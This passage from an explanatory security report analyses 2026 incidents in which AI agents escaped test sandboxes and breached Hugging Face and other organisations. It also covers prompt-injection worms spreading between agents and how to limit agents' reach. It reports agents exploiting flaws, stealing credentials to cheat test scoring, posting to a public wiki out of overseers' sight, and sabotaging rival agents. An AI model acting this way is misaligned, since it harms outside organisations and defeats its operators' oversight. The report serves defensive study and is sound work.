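Agents had also escaped before July, using the package service to reach the internet on 26 May. In late June they gained administrator control of the service, and on 4 July their activity knocked it out. OpenAI then blocked the flaw it knew about, removed the login that all the test runs shared, restricted what agents could ask the service to do, and had a rebuilt version running by 6 July.

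Three early attempts to get out through the rebuilt service failed. OpenAI restarted its cybersecurity tests on 7 July, and just after midnight on 8 July an agent reached the internet again.

This is about as close as the incident comes to a test of patching against removing edges. OpenAI had fixed one flaw, but the agents could still connect to a complicated program that had internet access, and they found another flaw in it. *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (Willison, 2026) reports that the program's release notes later listed eight flaws credited to OpenAI. Not all eight would have provided a way out, but an agent needed only one that did. After the July incident, OpenAI removed the program from the test environment, which closes this route however many flaws the program still has.

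Some of the access the agents had gained remained after they were removed. On 19 July, agents running a different model found a stolen signing key that earlier agents had left in the package service's storage, and used it to regain administrator access. Similarly, in the 2026 worm experiment, a copy that the researchers had missed still held working credentials.

### What the agents did not reach

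Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no sign of tampering with its public models, datasets or apps, or with the software it publishes. The company's later timeline says the agents accessed only five datasets of customer content, whose names suggest a connection with ExploitGym or a related test, CyberGym. The agents read an internal database but didn't change it, and noze adds that network records rule out bulk copying.

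Only the agents' failed attempts are evidence that the network's structure limited them. They had permission to change some of Hugging Face's source code and proposed a change aimed at the system that builds its software. The rule on what that system may run prevented the dangerous outcome, and the change never became part of a release. *Inside the HuggingFace AI Agent Intrusion (Part 2)* (Hatagale) reports that cloud permissions also blocked every real change the agents attempted. But the agents sent their destructive cloud commands in a mode that, as Fortune (2026) explains, simulates an action without carrying it out, so they tested the cloud permissions less severely than a saboteur would have.

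The agents' narrow goal better explains why they took so little customer data. By 12 July they had administrator rights on several clusters and credentials for databases, cloud storage and the company's messaging system. An ordinary data thief with that access would probably have taken far more.

Hugging Face thinks the agents wanted to steal the test's solutions. Wijk and colleagues, who examined about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' work, conclude that the agents mainly wanted to find out how the test would score them. Many had already worked out the answer they needed to submit, but expected the scorer to check how they had got it. OpenAI says its scorer didn't check this, so the attack didn't improve the agents' scores. Most of Hugging Face's customer data would have been useless for either purpose.

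Luck also limited how far the agents spread. They replaced a trusted file in OpenAI's package service with one of their own, and any test machine that loaded it would have run their program. The network left this route open, but OpenAI found no evidence that any machine loaded the file while it was there.

OpenAI's agents put a small control program on 41 of Hugging Face's dataset workers. That number doesn't measure how many machines they could have taken over, because they were looking for information about a test and had little reason to take over a machine that didn't have any. The models themselves kept running on OpenAI's computers, and neither company reports any attempt to copy them elsewhere. Schneier asks how the incident differs from the Morris worm, another experiment that escaped. One difference is that the Morris worm tried to spread wherever it could, so the number of machines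 it infected is some evidence of its limits.

### How long the break-ins went unnoticed

The agents got their first secrets from a Hugging Face production machine early on Saturday 11 July and ran their first commands there that afternoon. Less than 13 hours after those commands, they had administrator or similar access to several clusters. Hugging Face's detection system had linked the warning signs, but it rated the alert too low to page the staff on call. The last recorded action came on Monday afternoon, about 58 hours after the first secrets leaked. The security team had already cut off network access by then.

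Detection may not be the only reason the attack ended. Wijk and colleagues found that many agents' runs stopped early on 12 July, for reasons they couldn't establish. The number of actions Hugging Face recovered had already fallen from 7,677 on the Saturday to 3,892 on the Sunday.

Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 actions over four and a half days, or fewer than three a minute. That is far slower than a worm like Code Red, so a throttle designed for worms would probably have missed it. Most of the actions achieved nothing. In conclusions that skybrian reposts in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, the company describes the individual weaknesses as familiar ones that a capable person could also have found. The agents differed from a person in how many paths they could try.

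Suppose one attempt in a thousand reveals a useful next step. Someone who makes 100 attempts has about a 10% chance of finding at least one, while someone who makes 17,600 can expect to find about 18. Defenders also have to search through thousands of log entries from failed attempts to find the few steps that worked.

OpenAI took longer than Hugging Face to understand what was happening. On 27 June, its monitoring flagged agents scanning the research network. Staff traced this to ExploitGym and advised that there was no need to stop the test. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was behind it, and OpenAI contacted the company the next day as a customer concerned about its own data. OpenAI linked the attack to its own agents only on 20 July, 12 days after they had reached the internet and a week after their last recorded action at Hugging Face.

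By then the agents had also broken further into OpenAI's own research systems. An alert on 19 July set off the investigation, but staff didn't begin stopping the tests for another five and a half hours. In that time, agents read 956 stored secrets and took full control of a server. OpenAI says its new monitoring of the models' written reasoning would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face.

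### Test machines that were online by mistake

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs for similar cases. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes six runs in which its Claude models got into the systems of three real organisations. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but they were online because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, the company that provided the test environment.

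In four of the runs, the fictional company that Claude Opus 4.7 was supposed to attack had the same name as a real website. The model had trouble reaching the fictional target and attacked the real company instead. It obtained credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of real data.

An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets before breaking into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the company was real.

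Claude Mythos 5 reached machines it had never looked for by uploading a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of Python software. It intended the package for a fictional company, but 15 real systems downloaded and ran it in the roughly one hour it was available. One was a security company's scanner, which held credentials that let Claude into more of that company's systems. Claude needed no path to each victim because the victims fetched the program themselves, as with the update server that spread NotPetya. PyPI's security systems removed the package, and this quick detection probably limited the damage.

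In each of these break-ins, Claude exploited only basic mistakes, such as weak passwords and pages that didn't require a login. The organisations' only protection from the models would have been a boundary around the test environment, which was missing.

The earliest cases dated from April, so about three months passed before Anthropic found them. It managed to contact two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed anything. Six runs out of 141,006 is about one in 23,500. At that rate, a trial of 1,000 runs would have a 4% chance of including at least one break-in. However, four of the six came from the same exercise, which suggests that the risk depends heavily on the scenario and an average rate could be misleading.

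The models also responded differently to signs that their targets were real. Opus 4.7 recognised that they were real in all four of its runs and carried on. Mythos 5 considered the possibility but decided it was still in a simulation. The research model stopped by itself, which limited its reach, but only after it had broken in. Anthropic cautions that three incidents are not a controlled comparison.

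### Assumed and actual connections

In each case, somebody relied on a boundary that was missing or had a way around it.

| Who | What they assumed | What was true | What could have revealed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and Irregular | The test machines were offline | They had direct internet access | Trying to connect from a test machine |
| OpenAI | The test machines were isolated from the internet | They could use a service that was online | Following every chain of links outward |
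| Hugging Face | A stolen credential would open one cluster at most | One credential opened several | Listing every account with administrator rights on more than one cluster |
| The security company | PyPI packages were safe to install | Its scanner ran a malicious one and held useful credentials | Checking what an intruder on the scanner could reach |

Anthropic's mistake would have been the easiest to catch, because one attempted connection would have exposed it. OpenAI would have passed the same check, because its network controls blocked an agent's attempt to connect to the internet directly. The agent then went through the package service instead. In graph terms, OpenAI had removed the edge from the test machines to the internet but left a longer path. OpenAI now says that blocking direct access is insufficient if machines can exploit shared services that "may provide transitive paths"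 to the outside.

To find such a path, a defender has to assume that an intruder controls each shared service and then work out what that service can reach. A map of OpenAI's test environment made this way would have been pessimistic in April but accurate by July.

Anthropic had mistakenly told the models that they had no internet access, so they treated real companies as part of the exercise. Anthropic thinks clearer instructions about which systems were in scope would probably have prevented this. A correct description of the network might therefore have limited the models' reach even with the internet connection open.

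In October 2026, Anthropic reported that its models had taken unintended actions on real websites, and it suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations. This protects outside systems without relying on a model to recognise which systems are real. But OpenAI's test machines had no live internet access either, so the suspension will work only if the machines also have no indirect route to the internet.

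## Can misbehaviour spread between agents through their messages?

OpenAI had meant to keep the agents that attacked Hugging Face isolated from one another. Most of them joined the attack after reading other agents' messages, although nobody had broken into them or copied a program onto their machines. An agent can pick up misbehaviour from text and pass it on to other agents that read what it writes.

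### How an agent picks up instructions from text

A language model receives its owner's instructions and the material it is working on as one stream of text. If an email or a web page contains something that looks like an instruction, the model may follow it. Security researchers call this prompt injection. The text can spread like a worm if it also gets the agent to send the same text to others.

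Many agents keep notes, settings and memories in files that they reload at the start of a session or on a schedule. If text from a message gets into one of these files, it can affect the agent long after the message is gone. Zha and Wang (2026), in *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms*, therefore argue that reading can be more dangerous for an agent than writing. Opening a text file normally does nothing to a computer, but an agent may act on what it reads.

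When misbehaviour spreads through messages, only text moves between agents, whereas the worm that Guan and colleagues built had to copy itself onto each new machine. The agent that reads the text already has a model, tools and access rights, so the attacker needs no graphics processor, software flaw or stolen password.

In graph terms, there is an edge from A to B if B reads something that A can write. Suppose a support agent reads customers' emails and adds notes to a shared file, and a billing agent reads that file and can issue refunds. A firewall may block every connection between the two agents, but an instruction in a customer's email could still reach the billing agent through the file. The firewall's map shows only that both agents are allowed to open the file.

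Text can also reach many agents without any of them passing it on. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* distinguishes spread between agents from two other routes. Somebody can plant the text in a product before its release, or plant it later in something that many agents load. If a thousand agents install the same poisoned add-on, cutting the links between them won't protect them from it.

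### Two early demonstrations

Cohen, Bitton and Nassi (2024) built a worm for AI email assistants, known as Morris II after the 1988 Morris worm. An assistant that read an email containing the worm could copy it into emails it sent. According to the paper *AgentWorm*, the worm never gained lasting control of an assistant and stopped spreading once the assistant no longer retrieved that email.

In the same year, Gu and colleagues simulated up to a million agents that chatted in random pairs, with one agent in each pair asking questions and the other answering. An infected asker passed on a doctored image with probability β, and infected agents recovered with probability γ in each round. If c is the infected share, half of the infected agents are asking in any round, and a share 1 − c of their partners are healthy. The infected share therefore changes by about

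βc(1 − c)/2 − γc

per round. A small outbreak grows if β is more than twice γ, and it levels off when the infected share reaches 1 − 2γ/β. If every contact succeeds and nobody recovers, the number of infected agents at first grows by half in each round, so one becomes about a thousand in 17 rounds. Any agent could meet any other in this simulation, so it had no topology to slow the spread.

### Tests on agents that people use

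*AgentWorm* tested OpenClaw, an open-source program for running personal agents that has more than 40,000 active copies. The researchers ran 2,250 trials on a private network with five language models. They counted a trial as a success only if the agent saved the worm's text in its own settings, carried out a planted command after a restart, and passed the text on. The overall success rate was 63%, ranging from 40% with the most resistant model to 84% with the most compliant.

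They also started 90 chains of infection and followed each for up to five hops:

| How the text travelled | Success in the main trials | Success per hop in the chains | Average length of chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| An add-on from a public marketplace | 82% | 96% | 4.8 hops |
| A web page | 51% | 86% | 4.1 hops |
| A direct message | 55% | 74% | 3.0 hops |

The chain tests probably used only the most compliant model, which would help explain their higher success rates. Direct messages succeeded least often in the chains because each agent reworded the text before passing it on, gradually turning orders into suggestions. Add-ons and web pages stayed the same at every hop. Zha and Wang report that they could make text more likely to survive summarising and rewording, but they give no figures.

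Allowing up to three attempts raised the success rate from 54% to 78% against DeepSeek-V3.2, but only from 48% to 56% against GLM-5.

The earlier estimate that each infected agent infects at least two others is probably too low for these conditions, because it uses the rate of full success, and an agent that refuses to carry out the planted command can still pass on the text. The most resistant model passed it on in 55% of trials, which gives a reproduction number of about 2.8 with five contacts, instead of 2.0. Spread could be slower in real channels, where people might notice the strange messages and other traffic would compete with them.

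*AgentWorm* also projects what would happen if owners cleaned a fixed share γ of infected agents in each round and cleaned agents could catch the text again. With k contacts per round and a success rate p, the infected share settles at

1 + ln(1 − γ)/ln(1 + kp),

or at zero if this is negative. The table uses the average success rate of 63%.

| Contacts per round | Infected share if owners clean 5% per round | Infected share if owners clean 50% per round |
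|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 0% |
| 2 | 94% | 15% |
| 5 | 96% | 51% |

Reducing agents' contacts makes little difference when cleaning is slow but a large difference when it is fast. Like the earlier estimate, the formula doesn't account for hubs or separate groups.

Zha and Wang tested three agent programs, which they don't name because the makers were still fixing the problem. In each, an infection spread over three hops without human help after the first message. It also spread from one program to another because the agents shared a chat channel. In a further test, an agent with few permissions passed the planted text to an agent that could run programs, and the second agent did what the attacker wanted. Both language models they compared followed the planted text every time, but Zha and Wang don't report the number of trials, so this result is hard to weigh.

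### Which permissions stop the spread?

Restricting what an agent may do can prevent damage without preventing spread. *AgentWorm* compared OpenClaw's own security settings on four of the models:

| Setting | Agent saves the text | Agent carries out the command | Agent passes the text on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 79% | 71% | 76% |
| Restricted commands | 75% | 0% | 70% |
| Sandbox that discards changes to files | 0% | 0% | 0% |

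An owner who restricted commands would see no damage while the agent kept infecting others. The sandbox worked much better, but few people seem to use it. Of 14 configuration files from active deployments and 36 from users' backups, none turned on either protection. Most of the backups required callers to log in, but that does little to stop text that arrives in a permitted conversation.

Written warnings in an agent's instructions helped somewhat. The most specific ones reduced the success rate from 65% to 37%.

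When Zha and Wang turned off messaging, an infected agent stayed infected but couldn't spread the text. When they turned off file writing instead, the agent couldn't keep the text but could still spread it. Turning off both kept the agent from keeping or spreading the text, but also left it unable to do its normal work.

Their second result seems to conflict with the success of the sandbox, which also prevents lasting changes to files. The likely explanation is that *AgentWorm* checked for spread in a new conversation, and an agent that can't save the text would have lost it by then. The agent could still pass the text on during the conversation in which it first read it. If so, a sandbox would shorten the time an agent stays infectious without removing any edges from the network.

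### Does a sparser communication graph help?

In theory, restricting which agents can message each other should limit the spread, but the benefit shrinks as the infectious text gets better at spreading. As an example, we can take ten agents, one of them infected, and assume that each link carries the infection independently with one of the per-hop success rates that *AgentWorm* measured.

| Who writes to whom | Others infected on average, direct message (74% per hop) | Others infected on average, add-on (96% per hop) |
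|---|---|---|
| One-way chain, starting with the first agent | 2.7 | 7.4 |
| Star, starting away from the centre | 5.1 | 8.3 |
| Everyone to everyone | 9.0 | 9.0 |

With direct messages, the chain protects most of the group, but with an add-on it protects fewer than two of the nine agents on average. Agents that run the same model may all accept or all reject the same text, so real outbreaks could be more all-or-nothing than these averages suggest.

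Experiments on real language models give limited support. *NetSafe* (Yu and colleagues, 2024) found that highly connected groups were more susceptible to harmful content, and that groups were safer when their members were further from the attacker. *AgentSafe* (2025) tested a defence that controls which information agents share, on chains, rings, trees and fully connected groups of four to ten agents. The defence helped on every shape, and for nine agents in a ring it reduced the attack score from about 78 to 46. Without the defence, larger groups tended to fare worse. This is better evidence for controlling what agents share than for choosing a particular network shape.

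More recent results don't show that sparser networks are always safer. In *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security*, Hagag, Anderson and colleagues (2026) gave harmful requests to single agents and to groups arranged in different ways, mostly using the older model GPT-4o. On desktop tasks, a single agent completed 4.5% of the harmful requests, a star 9.1%, a fully connected group 13.6% and a chain 15.9%. There were only 44 requests, so the chain completed seven and the fully connected group six, a difference far too small to rank them.

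How a group divided the work mattered more. On browser tasks, groups that all had a star layout completed 3% to 38% of harmful requests. Splitting a request among specialists often made it succeed, because each specialist saw only a small, innocent-looking step. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Anderson concludes more generally that a group of agents can be unsafe even if each member is safe alone. But Hagag and colleagues measured whether a user could misuse a group, and a graph that makes misuse easier might still slow an infection.

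Links between groups may deserve more attention than links within them. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* gives an invented example with two kinds of agent. An infection would die out within either kind alone, but because each kind also infects the other, the combined reproduction number is 1.092. Isolating agents from outside contacts and preventing them from keeping the infectious text lowers it to 0.381.

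### What does less communication cost?

The desktop tests can't settle this question because there was almost no performance to lose. The single agent completed only 2% of the harmless tasks, and the star groups completed none.

An experiment in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) provides better evidence. In it, 45 agents with a shared forum looked for flaws in 15 software projects. Using the model Mythos Preview, they found 266 flaws while generating 27 million tokens, compared with 21 flaws and 6.5 million tokens for independent agents. However, about half of the forum group's finds were in parts of the code where the independent agents hadn't been told to look. In the parts both groups searched, they found about as many flaws per token. Agents that can work separately might therefore lose little without a forum, although the forum did let them specialise.

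Performance can fall much further when agents need each other's information. In another experiment, Anthropic divided the facts needed for a decision among four agents and let them discuss it. Groups chose the best option only 17% to 36% of the time with most models, and about 85% of the time with Mythos 5. Single agents that had all the facts were right nearly every time, so poor communication reduced the groups' accuracy even though all their links were intact.

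Extra links can also protect an agent from false information. Anthropic had an agent choose routes using reports from four others, one of which sometimes lied. The reports overlapped, so a careful agent could compare them and notice contradictions, which it couldn't have done with only one source. As the lies became more frequent, Mythos 5's accuracy stayed near 85%, while the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 62%.

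### How a shared board connects everyone

If every agent can read and write to one board, each is two steps from every other, even if no two have a direct link. This takes one link from each agent to the board and one back, so 1,200 agents need 2,400 links. Linking every pair directly in both directions would take more than 1.4 million. A board also keeps messages for agents that haven't started yet. Shared memories, files and code stores can all work this way.

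In OpenAI's July tests, about 1,200 agents used the main message board, which agents had improvised inside the internal package service. Wijk and colleagues found that 53 agents had posted within three hours of the first message. On 11 July, after one agent confirmed a way to read files from Hugging Face's servers, the share of agents on the board that took part in the attack rose from about 20% to over 90%.

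These agents recognised that the attack was out of scope and unethical, but they thought it would help the group's effort to cheat on the test, and they generally wanted to help their peers. A filter that looks for hidden commands could miss messages like theirs, many of which just shared ideas and results. The board's influence was limited, though, because most of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched never used it.

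A message board is in principle an excellent chokepoint, because removing it separates all the agents at once, but this works only if they can't make another. OpenAI erased an earlier board on 6 July when it replaced the package service, but every agent could still write to the new service. Agents were leaving each other messages there by the afternoon of 8 July, and they set up the main board that night.

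Agents can use even a public price list as a shared message board. Anthropic had three to eight agents run competing shops. The agents agreed on minimum prices by the third round when they had a private channel. When they had no direct channel, they still matched each other's prices to the penny by reading the public listings.

### Messages on a public wiki

Agents can also communicate outside the network their owner controls. TechSpot's *OpenAI agents turned an obscure German wiki into a message board* (2026) cites a September 2026 Reuters report that OpenAI agents had turned an obscure German programming wiki into a bulletin board. In *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board*, Von Arx, Slade Byrd and colleagues (2026) found about 18,000 of the agents' posts on the wiki, which had received only 20 edits in the previous decade.

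The agents were looking up information on the web as part of a timed task. OpenAI had allowed them to read websites but had tried to prevent them from writing to any. They found a way to write anyway, first posted to the wiki on 24 May, and used it heavily from 16 June to share answers and ways around their restrictions. In one case, 14 minutes after an agent's method appeared, another agent reported that it had worked. Von Arx and colleagues believe this was a separate group from the agents that attacked Hugging Face.

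A map of OpenAI's own network would have shown many agents with permission to read the web but no links between them, because the agents were linked through a wiki on somebody else's website. The link was hard to break by deleting pages. When an agent noticed that the wiki's administrator was deleting pages in alphabetical order, it made a backup with a name near the end of the alphabet.

The posts stopped abruptly on 22 June, a day after the wiki first recorded visits from OpenAI's internet addresses. Von Arx and colleagues think OpenAI probably intervened. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that OpenAI later acknowledged it hadn't publicly disclosed the episode.

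Blocking this wiki might not have been enough, because researchers later found signs of similar activity on 12 more websites (Fortune, 2026). In October, the Wikimedia Foundation said it had found unapproved edits by agents it believes were OpenAI's (Bot Mutiny, *Wikimedia Says OpenAI Agents Edited Its Wikis*, 2026). Almost all were tests on pages that ordinary readers wouldn't see, so they are weak evidence of another working message board.

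The wiki posts show that agents took methods from one another, but they don't show how many agents would have cheated without the wiki. *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* reports 3,700 different names among the posts, but agents chose their own names, so one agent could have used several. The researchers had no access to the agents' reasoning, and agents that read the wiki without posting left no messages to count.

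### Agents with conflicting goals

Agents can also provoke each other without any malicious text. In August 2026, Anthropic reported an experiment in which three copies of the same model, working on a shared machine, each had to rewrite a program in a different programming language. At first, none of the copies knew that the others existed. Each model tested went through 120 four-hour runs.

The agents soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They locked each other's accounts, wrote programs that repeatedly shut down their rivals' work, and disguised some of their own programs as another agent's. Most runs with the older models Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended with one agent forcing the others out or with no settlement. With Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce, although in some, one agent had first locked the others out.

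The conflict came from the tasks Anthropic had set rather than from an infection, but it escalated through a shared machine much as misbehaviour can spread through a shared board. Each agent saw what the others had done to its work and responded in kind. They could do so much damage partly because they had administrator rights over each other's accounts. Removing those rights would have prevented the lockouts while still letting the agents communicate. That would probably have been better than cutting them off completely, because many of the truces began with a note or apology that one agent left for the others on the shared machine.

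## How should AI agents be deployed if reach is the limit?

Companies deploying agents can often keep the connections an agent needs for its job and remove rights it doesn't need, such as the administrator rights in that experiment. This limits the damage whether an outsider takes over the agent or the agent misbehaves.

### Forty agents and a build server

Suppose a company runs forty programming agents, each on its own machine, and they all use one build server to turn their code into finished programs. As a worst case, we can assume that an intruder can take over any machine it has a valid login for and use every credential it finds there.

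If the agents share one account that works on all 40 machines and the build server, an intruder on any of the 40 can log in to the other 39 and the server. If each agent has its own credential, valid only on the build server, the intruder can reach only the server. But if the server stores keys to all 40 machines so that it can deliver finished programs, the intruder can take those keys and reach the other 39 machines as well.

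| Arrangement | Direct links | Other machines an intruder can reach from one agent's machine |
|---|---|---|
| One shared account | 1,600 | 40 |
| Separate credentials, no keys on the build server | 40 | 1 |
| Separate credentials, keys to all forty machines on the build server | 80 | 40 |
| Four build servers, each used by ten agents and holding only their keys | 80 | 10 |

The agents can use a build server in all four arrangements, so they lose only automatic delivery in exchange for the small reach in the second row. The number of links is a poor guide to reach. Adding 40 keys undoes the benefit of removing 1,560 links, and the last two rows have the same number of links but very different reach.

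Deleting the keys isn't enough if the forty machines automatically run whatever the build server produces. An intruder on the server could still reach them by tampering with those programs, as NotPetya's creators did with an accounting update. The company would have to run the finished programs somewhere else.

The worst case may be too pessimistic, because an agent usually needs to send jobs to the build server but not to control it. Suppose an intruder that can only send jobs has a 10% chance of taking over the server through a flaw. Its average reach is then 0.1 machines if the server holds no keys and 4 if it holds all forty.

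### Calculating reach before and after a change

A company can calculate an agent's reachable set before switching it on. Staff list the machines, accounts and shared services, and draw an edge wherever control of one would give access to another. They start with the agent's machine, add every node that an edge leads to, and repeat this from the new nodes until a round adds nothing. If R₀ contains only the starting machine, each round is

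Rᵢ₊₁ = Rᵢ ∪ {v : some edge u→v starts in Rᵢ},

and the calculation ends when Rᵢ₊₁ = Rᵢ. With keys on the build server, round one adds the server, round two adds the other 39 machines and round three adds nothing. Even on a graph like Powell's, with over half a million edges, a computer needs only seconds for this.

Staff should repeat the calculation whenever permissions change, preferably before approving the change. A new edge u→v can extend the reach only of u and the nodes that can reach u, and it can add only v and the nodes that v can reach. For example, all forty machines can reach the build server, so storing the first of the forty keys there exposes one machine to the server and the 39 other machines, even though the key adds only one edge. After removing an edge, staff should redo the whole calculation, because another path may remain.

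Some access systems would make this easier. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), lists Next Generation Access Control, a standard that already stores access rules as a graph. A company using it could test a new rule on the graph before applying it. However, the rules wouldn't show a password left in a file, so staff would still have to search the machines for credentials.

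The map also needs edges for text that passes between agents, such as through a file that one agent writes and another reads. Staff should also run the calculation from each shared service, such as the package service that OpenAI's agents exploited. They should run it from all forty machines at once too, in case every agent loads the same malicious add-on.

### What to give each agent, and what it costs

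Each agent should have an account and keys that no other agent uses. This removes the links a shared account creates and lets staff cut off one agent without stopping the other 39. The guidance that the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with the US agency CISA and four other partners also recommends keeping a register of approved agents and blocking any agent or key that isn't on it.

The main drawback is the engineering time required. *Identity and Access Gaps in the Age of Autonomous AI* (Baron, 2026) reports a Cloud Security Alliance survey of 228 IT and security professionals. Asked how long it takes to set up and maintain logins for a typical agent, 23% said one to three days and 20% said four to ten, while 32% didn't know. At one to three days each, forty agents would take 40 to 120 days, though a company could reuse much of the work if the agents were alike.

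Credentials should expire when the agent finishes its task. Suppose the build server receives a key to each agent's machine for only half an hour a day, at times spread evenly around the clock. The server then holds an average of 0.8 keys at a time. An intruder that controls the server for an hour can get two or three keys instead of forty, but one that stays all day can use each key as it arrives. The company would also need to replace the server with a clean copy regularly, perhaps after every job.

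Expiring credentials require a service that issues them. An intruder that takes over this service could give itself access to everything, so the service needs as much protection as a domain controller. If the service breaks down, all the agents stop working.

Administrators shouldn't stay logged in to machines that agents use, because an agent that controls its machine can collect whatever credentials they leave there. The agencies recommend issuing credentials for privileged actions only when someone needs them. If an agent's machine goes wrong, staff can often delete and replace it instead of logging in to repair it. Deleting it destroys unfinished work and evidence of what happened, so the machine should send its logs somewhere the agent can't change them.

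Groups of agents should have few links between them. The agencies describe an imaginary customer-support agent that checks its permissions only when it starts. An intruder compromises a scheduling tool the agent uses, exploits the old approvals, and moves on to the agents that handle billing and refunds. Checking permissions on every request would have made the old approvals useless, and separating the agents would have protected the refunds. With fewer links, however, agents can share less of their work, which matters most when each has information the others need.

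Few agents need access to a model's weights or direct control of GPUs. Most can send their queries through a gateway that returns only answers. Staff can then stop an agent by cutting it off at the gateway, if they also block outside model services. The gateway could also limit each agent's queries. The worm that Guan and colleagues built needed hundreds of queries per target, so a cap of 1,000 a day would limit each copy to a few targets a day. But a programming agent with a heavy workload might need more than 1,000.

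Connections to the outside should go through a service that does one job, such as fetching approved software packages, and has no rights elsewhere in the company. An intruder that exploits a flaw in the service may get onto the internet, but it won't gain administrator access to anything else.

Blocking ordinary web traffic doesn't close every route. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* describes a weakness that the security company Check Point found in the environment where ChatGPT runs programs. The environment blocked web requests but still let programs look up internet addresses, and Check Point showed that these lookups could carry data out and commands in. OpenAI fixed the weakness in February 2026, and there was no evidence of abuse.

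The agencies suggest that a person approve outgoing connections. If each of the forty agents made 50 a day, that person would have to approve 2,000 a day, which would take almost 17 hours at 30 seconds each. Approval is more realistic if it applies only to destinations that no agent has used before.

### Guidance that is still incomplete

In December 2025, OWASP, a non-profit known for its lists of common software risks, published a list for AI agents, *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*. Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025) say they based its entries on real incidents. One entry, on the abuse of identities and privileges, covers leaked credentials that let agents act far outside their intended role. The security company Aikido summarises the remedies as short-lived credentials, permissions for a single task, a check on every action and a separate identity for each agent. The six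 agencies recommend much the same.

This agreement is reassuring, but it isn't evidence of how well the measures work. The agencies illustrate their advice with invented scenarios and don't estimate how much each measure would reduce an agent's reach.

NIST has mostly asked questions so far, including how to give an agent the least access it needs when nobody can fully predict what it will have to do. *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026) reports that NIST's draft drew over 600 formal responses and that NIST scheduled a session on the draft's next steps for November.

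One option is to limit the agent's total reach instead of predicting each action. The agent could request new permissions as it works, and the system could grant them automatically if its calculated reach stayed below a set number of machines. A person would decide on all other requests. The limit would also have to account for what is on each machine, since one payroll server may matter more than twenty test machines.

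### What permissions do agents actually hold?

Surveys suggest that few companies follow this advice consistently. In Baron's survey, 43% of respondents said their agents used shared accounts, 31% said agents acted under a person's identity, and 36% said agents had identities of their own (respondents could choose more than one answer). Almost three-quarters (74%) agreed that agents often get more access than they need, and only 18% said that an agent's own permissions usually determine its access.

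Long-lived credentials are also common. A third of Baron's respondents didn't know how often their agents' credentials changed, and 9% said rarely or never. In a survey of 205 security and infrastructure leaders, 67% still relied on fixed credentials for AI systems, and 70% said their AI systems had more access than a person in the same role would have (Teleport, 2026).

A larger survey, with 445 responses, found that agents had exceeded their intended permissions at 53% of organisations (Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Half of Organizations Experience AI Agent Scope Violations* (2026)). Only 8% said this never happened. The chief executive of Zenity, which paid for the survey, seems to be counting everyone who didn't answer "never" when he calls such violations routine at nine in ten organisations.

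All three surveys have this problem to some extent, because companies that sell tools for controlling agents paid for them. Zenity helped write the questions for one and Aembit for another. The results are probably a better guide to which practices are common than to exact percentages.

Teleport also found that 76% of organisations with over-privileged AI had suffered incidents, compared with 17% of those that limited access to the task. Excess access may well cause incidents, but some companies may have discovered that their AI had too much access because of an incident. Companies that use AI more heavily could also give it more access and have more incidents.

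Other evidence comes from examining systems directly instead of surveying people about their own companies. Tenable, another security company, examined its customers' cloud settings and found that 18% of organisations had roles with excessive rights that Amazon's AI services could take on. This is far below the survey figures, but it covers only one kind of access at one cloud provider. *SkillScope* (2026) examined skills, which are add-ons that give agents new abilities, and found that many collected data or took actions beyond what their purpose required. The category for general tools alone had 2,211 such skills. A company that carefully limits an agent's permissions could therefore still widen what the agent does by installing an add-on.

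Excess access is more dangerous if agents tend to use it. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) tests whether eleven models do, by offering them tools with different levels of access after checking that a weaker tool can do the job. It measures how often a model picks a more powerful tool and how much it tries before doing so. A company that never provides the powerful tool doesn't have to rely on the model's choice.

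### Treating models as insiders

In October 2026, Microsoft's chief executive argued in *Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era* (Nadella, 2026) that companies should treat AI models as insider risks, like employees who could use their legitimate access to do harm. He reasoned that any capable actor with access to important systems can make mistakes or be compromised, so companies should design for that from the start. His argument doesn't assume that models are malicious.

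Nadella's most important recommendation is to put the controls outside the model, where the model can't change them. This follows a security principle from the 1970s and fits the result of the 2026 worm experiment, in which only the barriers outside the worm's machines held.

Nadella also wants an authorised person to be able to stop a model mid-task. Many companies might struggle to do this quickly. In Baron's survey, only 29% were very confident that they could rapidly cut off a misbehaving agent's access, and 7% had no clear way to do so. In its July follow-up to the joint guidance, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) also called for ways to interrupt agents. According to GovTech Review's *ASD urges care in the adoption of agentic AI for cyber defence*, it also advised isolating agents and increasing their autonomy only gradually.

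Speaking in Sydney in November, Nadella said that every agent and model needs its own identity, permissions and audit trail, as an employee does (Neely, 2026, in *Treat your AI models as insider risk*). The comparison is useful because companies already know how to manage staff access. But forty copies of one model are more likely than forty employees to make the same mistake in the same minute, so a company that runs many agents on the same model should plan for losing all of them at once.

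Nadella recommends using several models so that no important result depends on just one. Like running different web servers, this makes it less likely that one malicious message will take over every agent, but more likely that at least one agent will fall for it. The trade-off is worthwhile if the agents have few links to each other, because one compromised agent then can't do much.

### Agents are useful because they are connected

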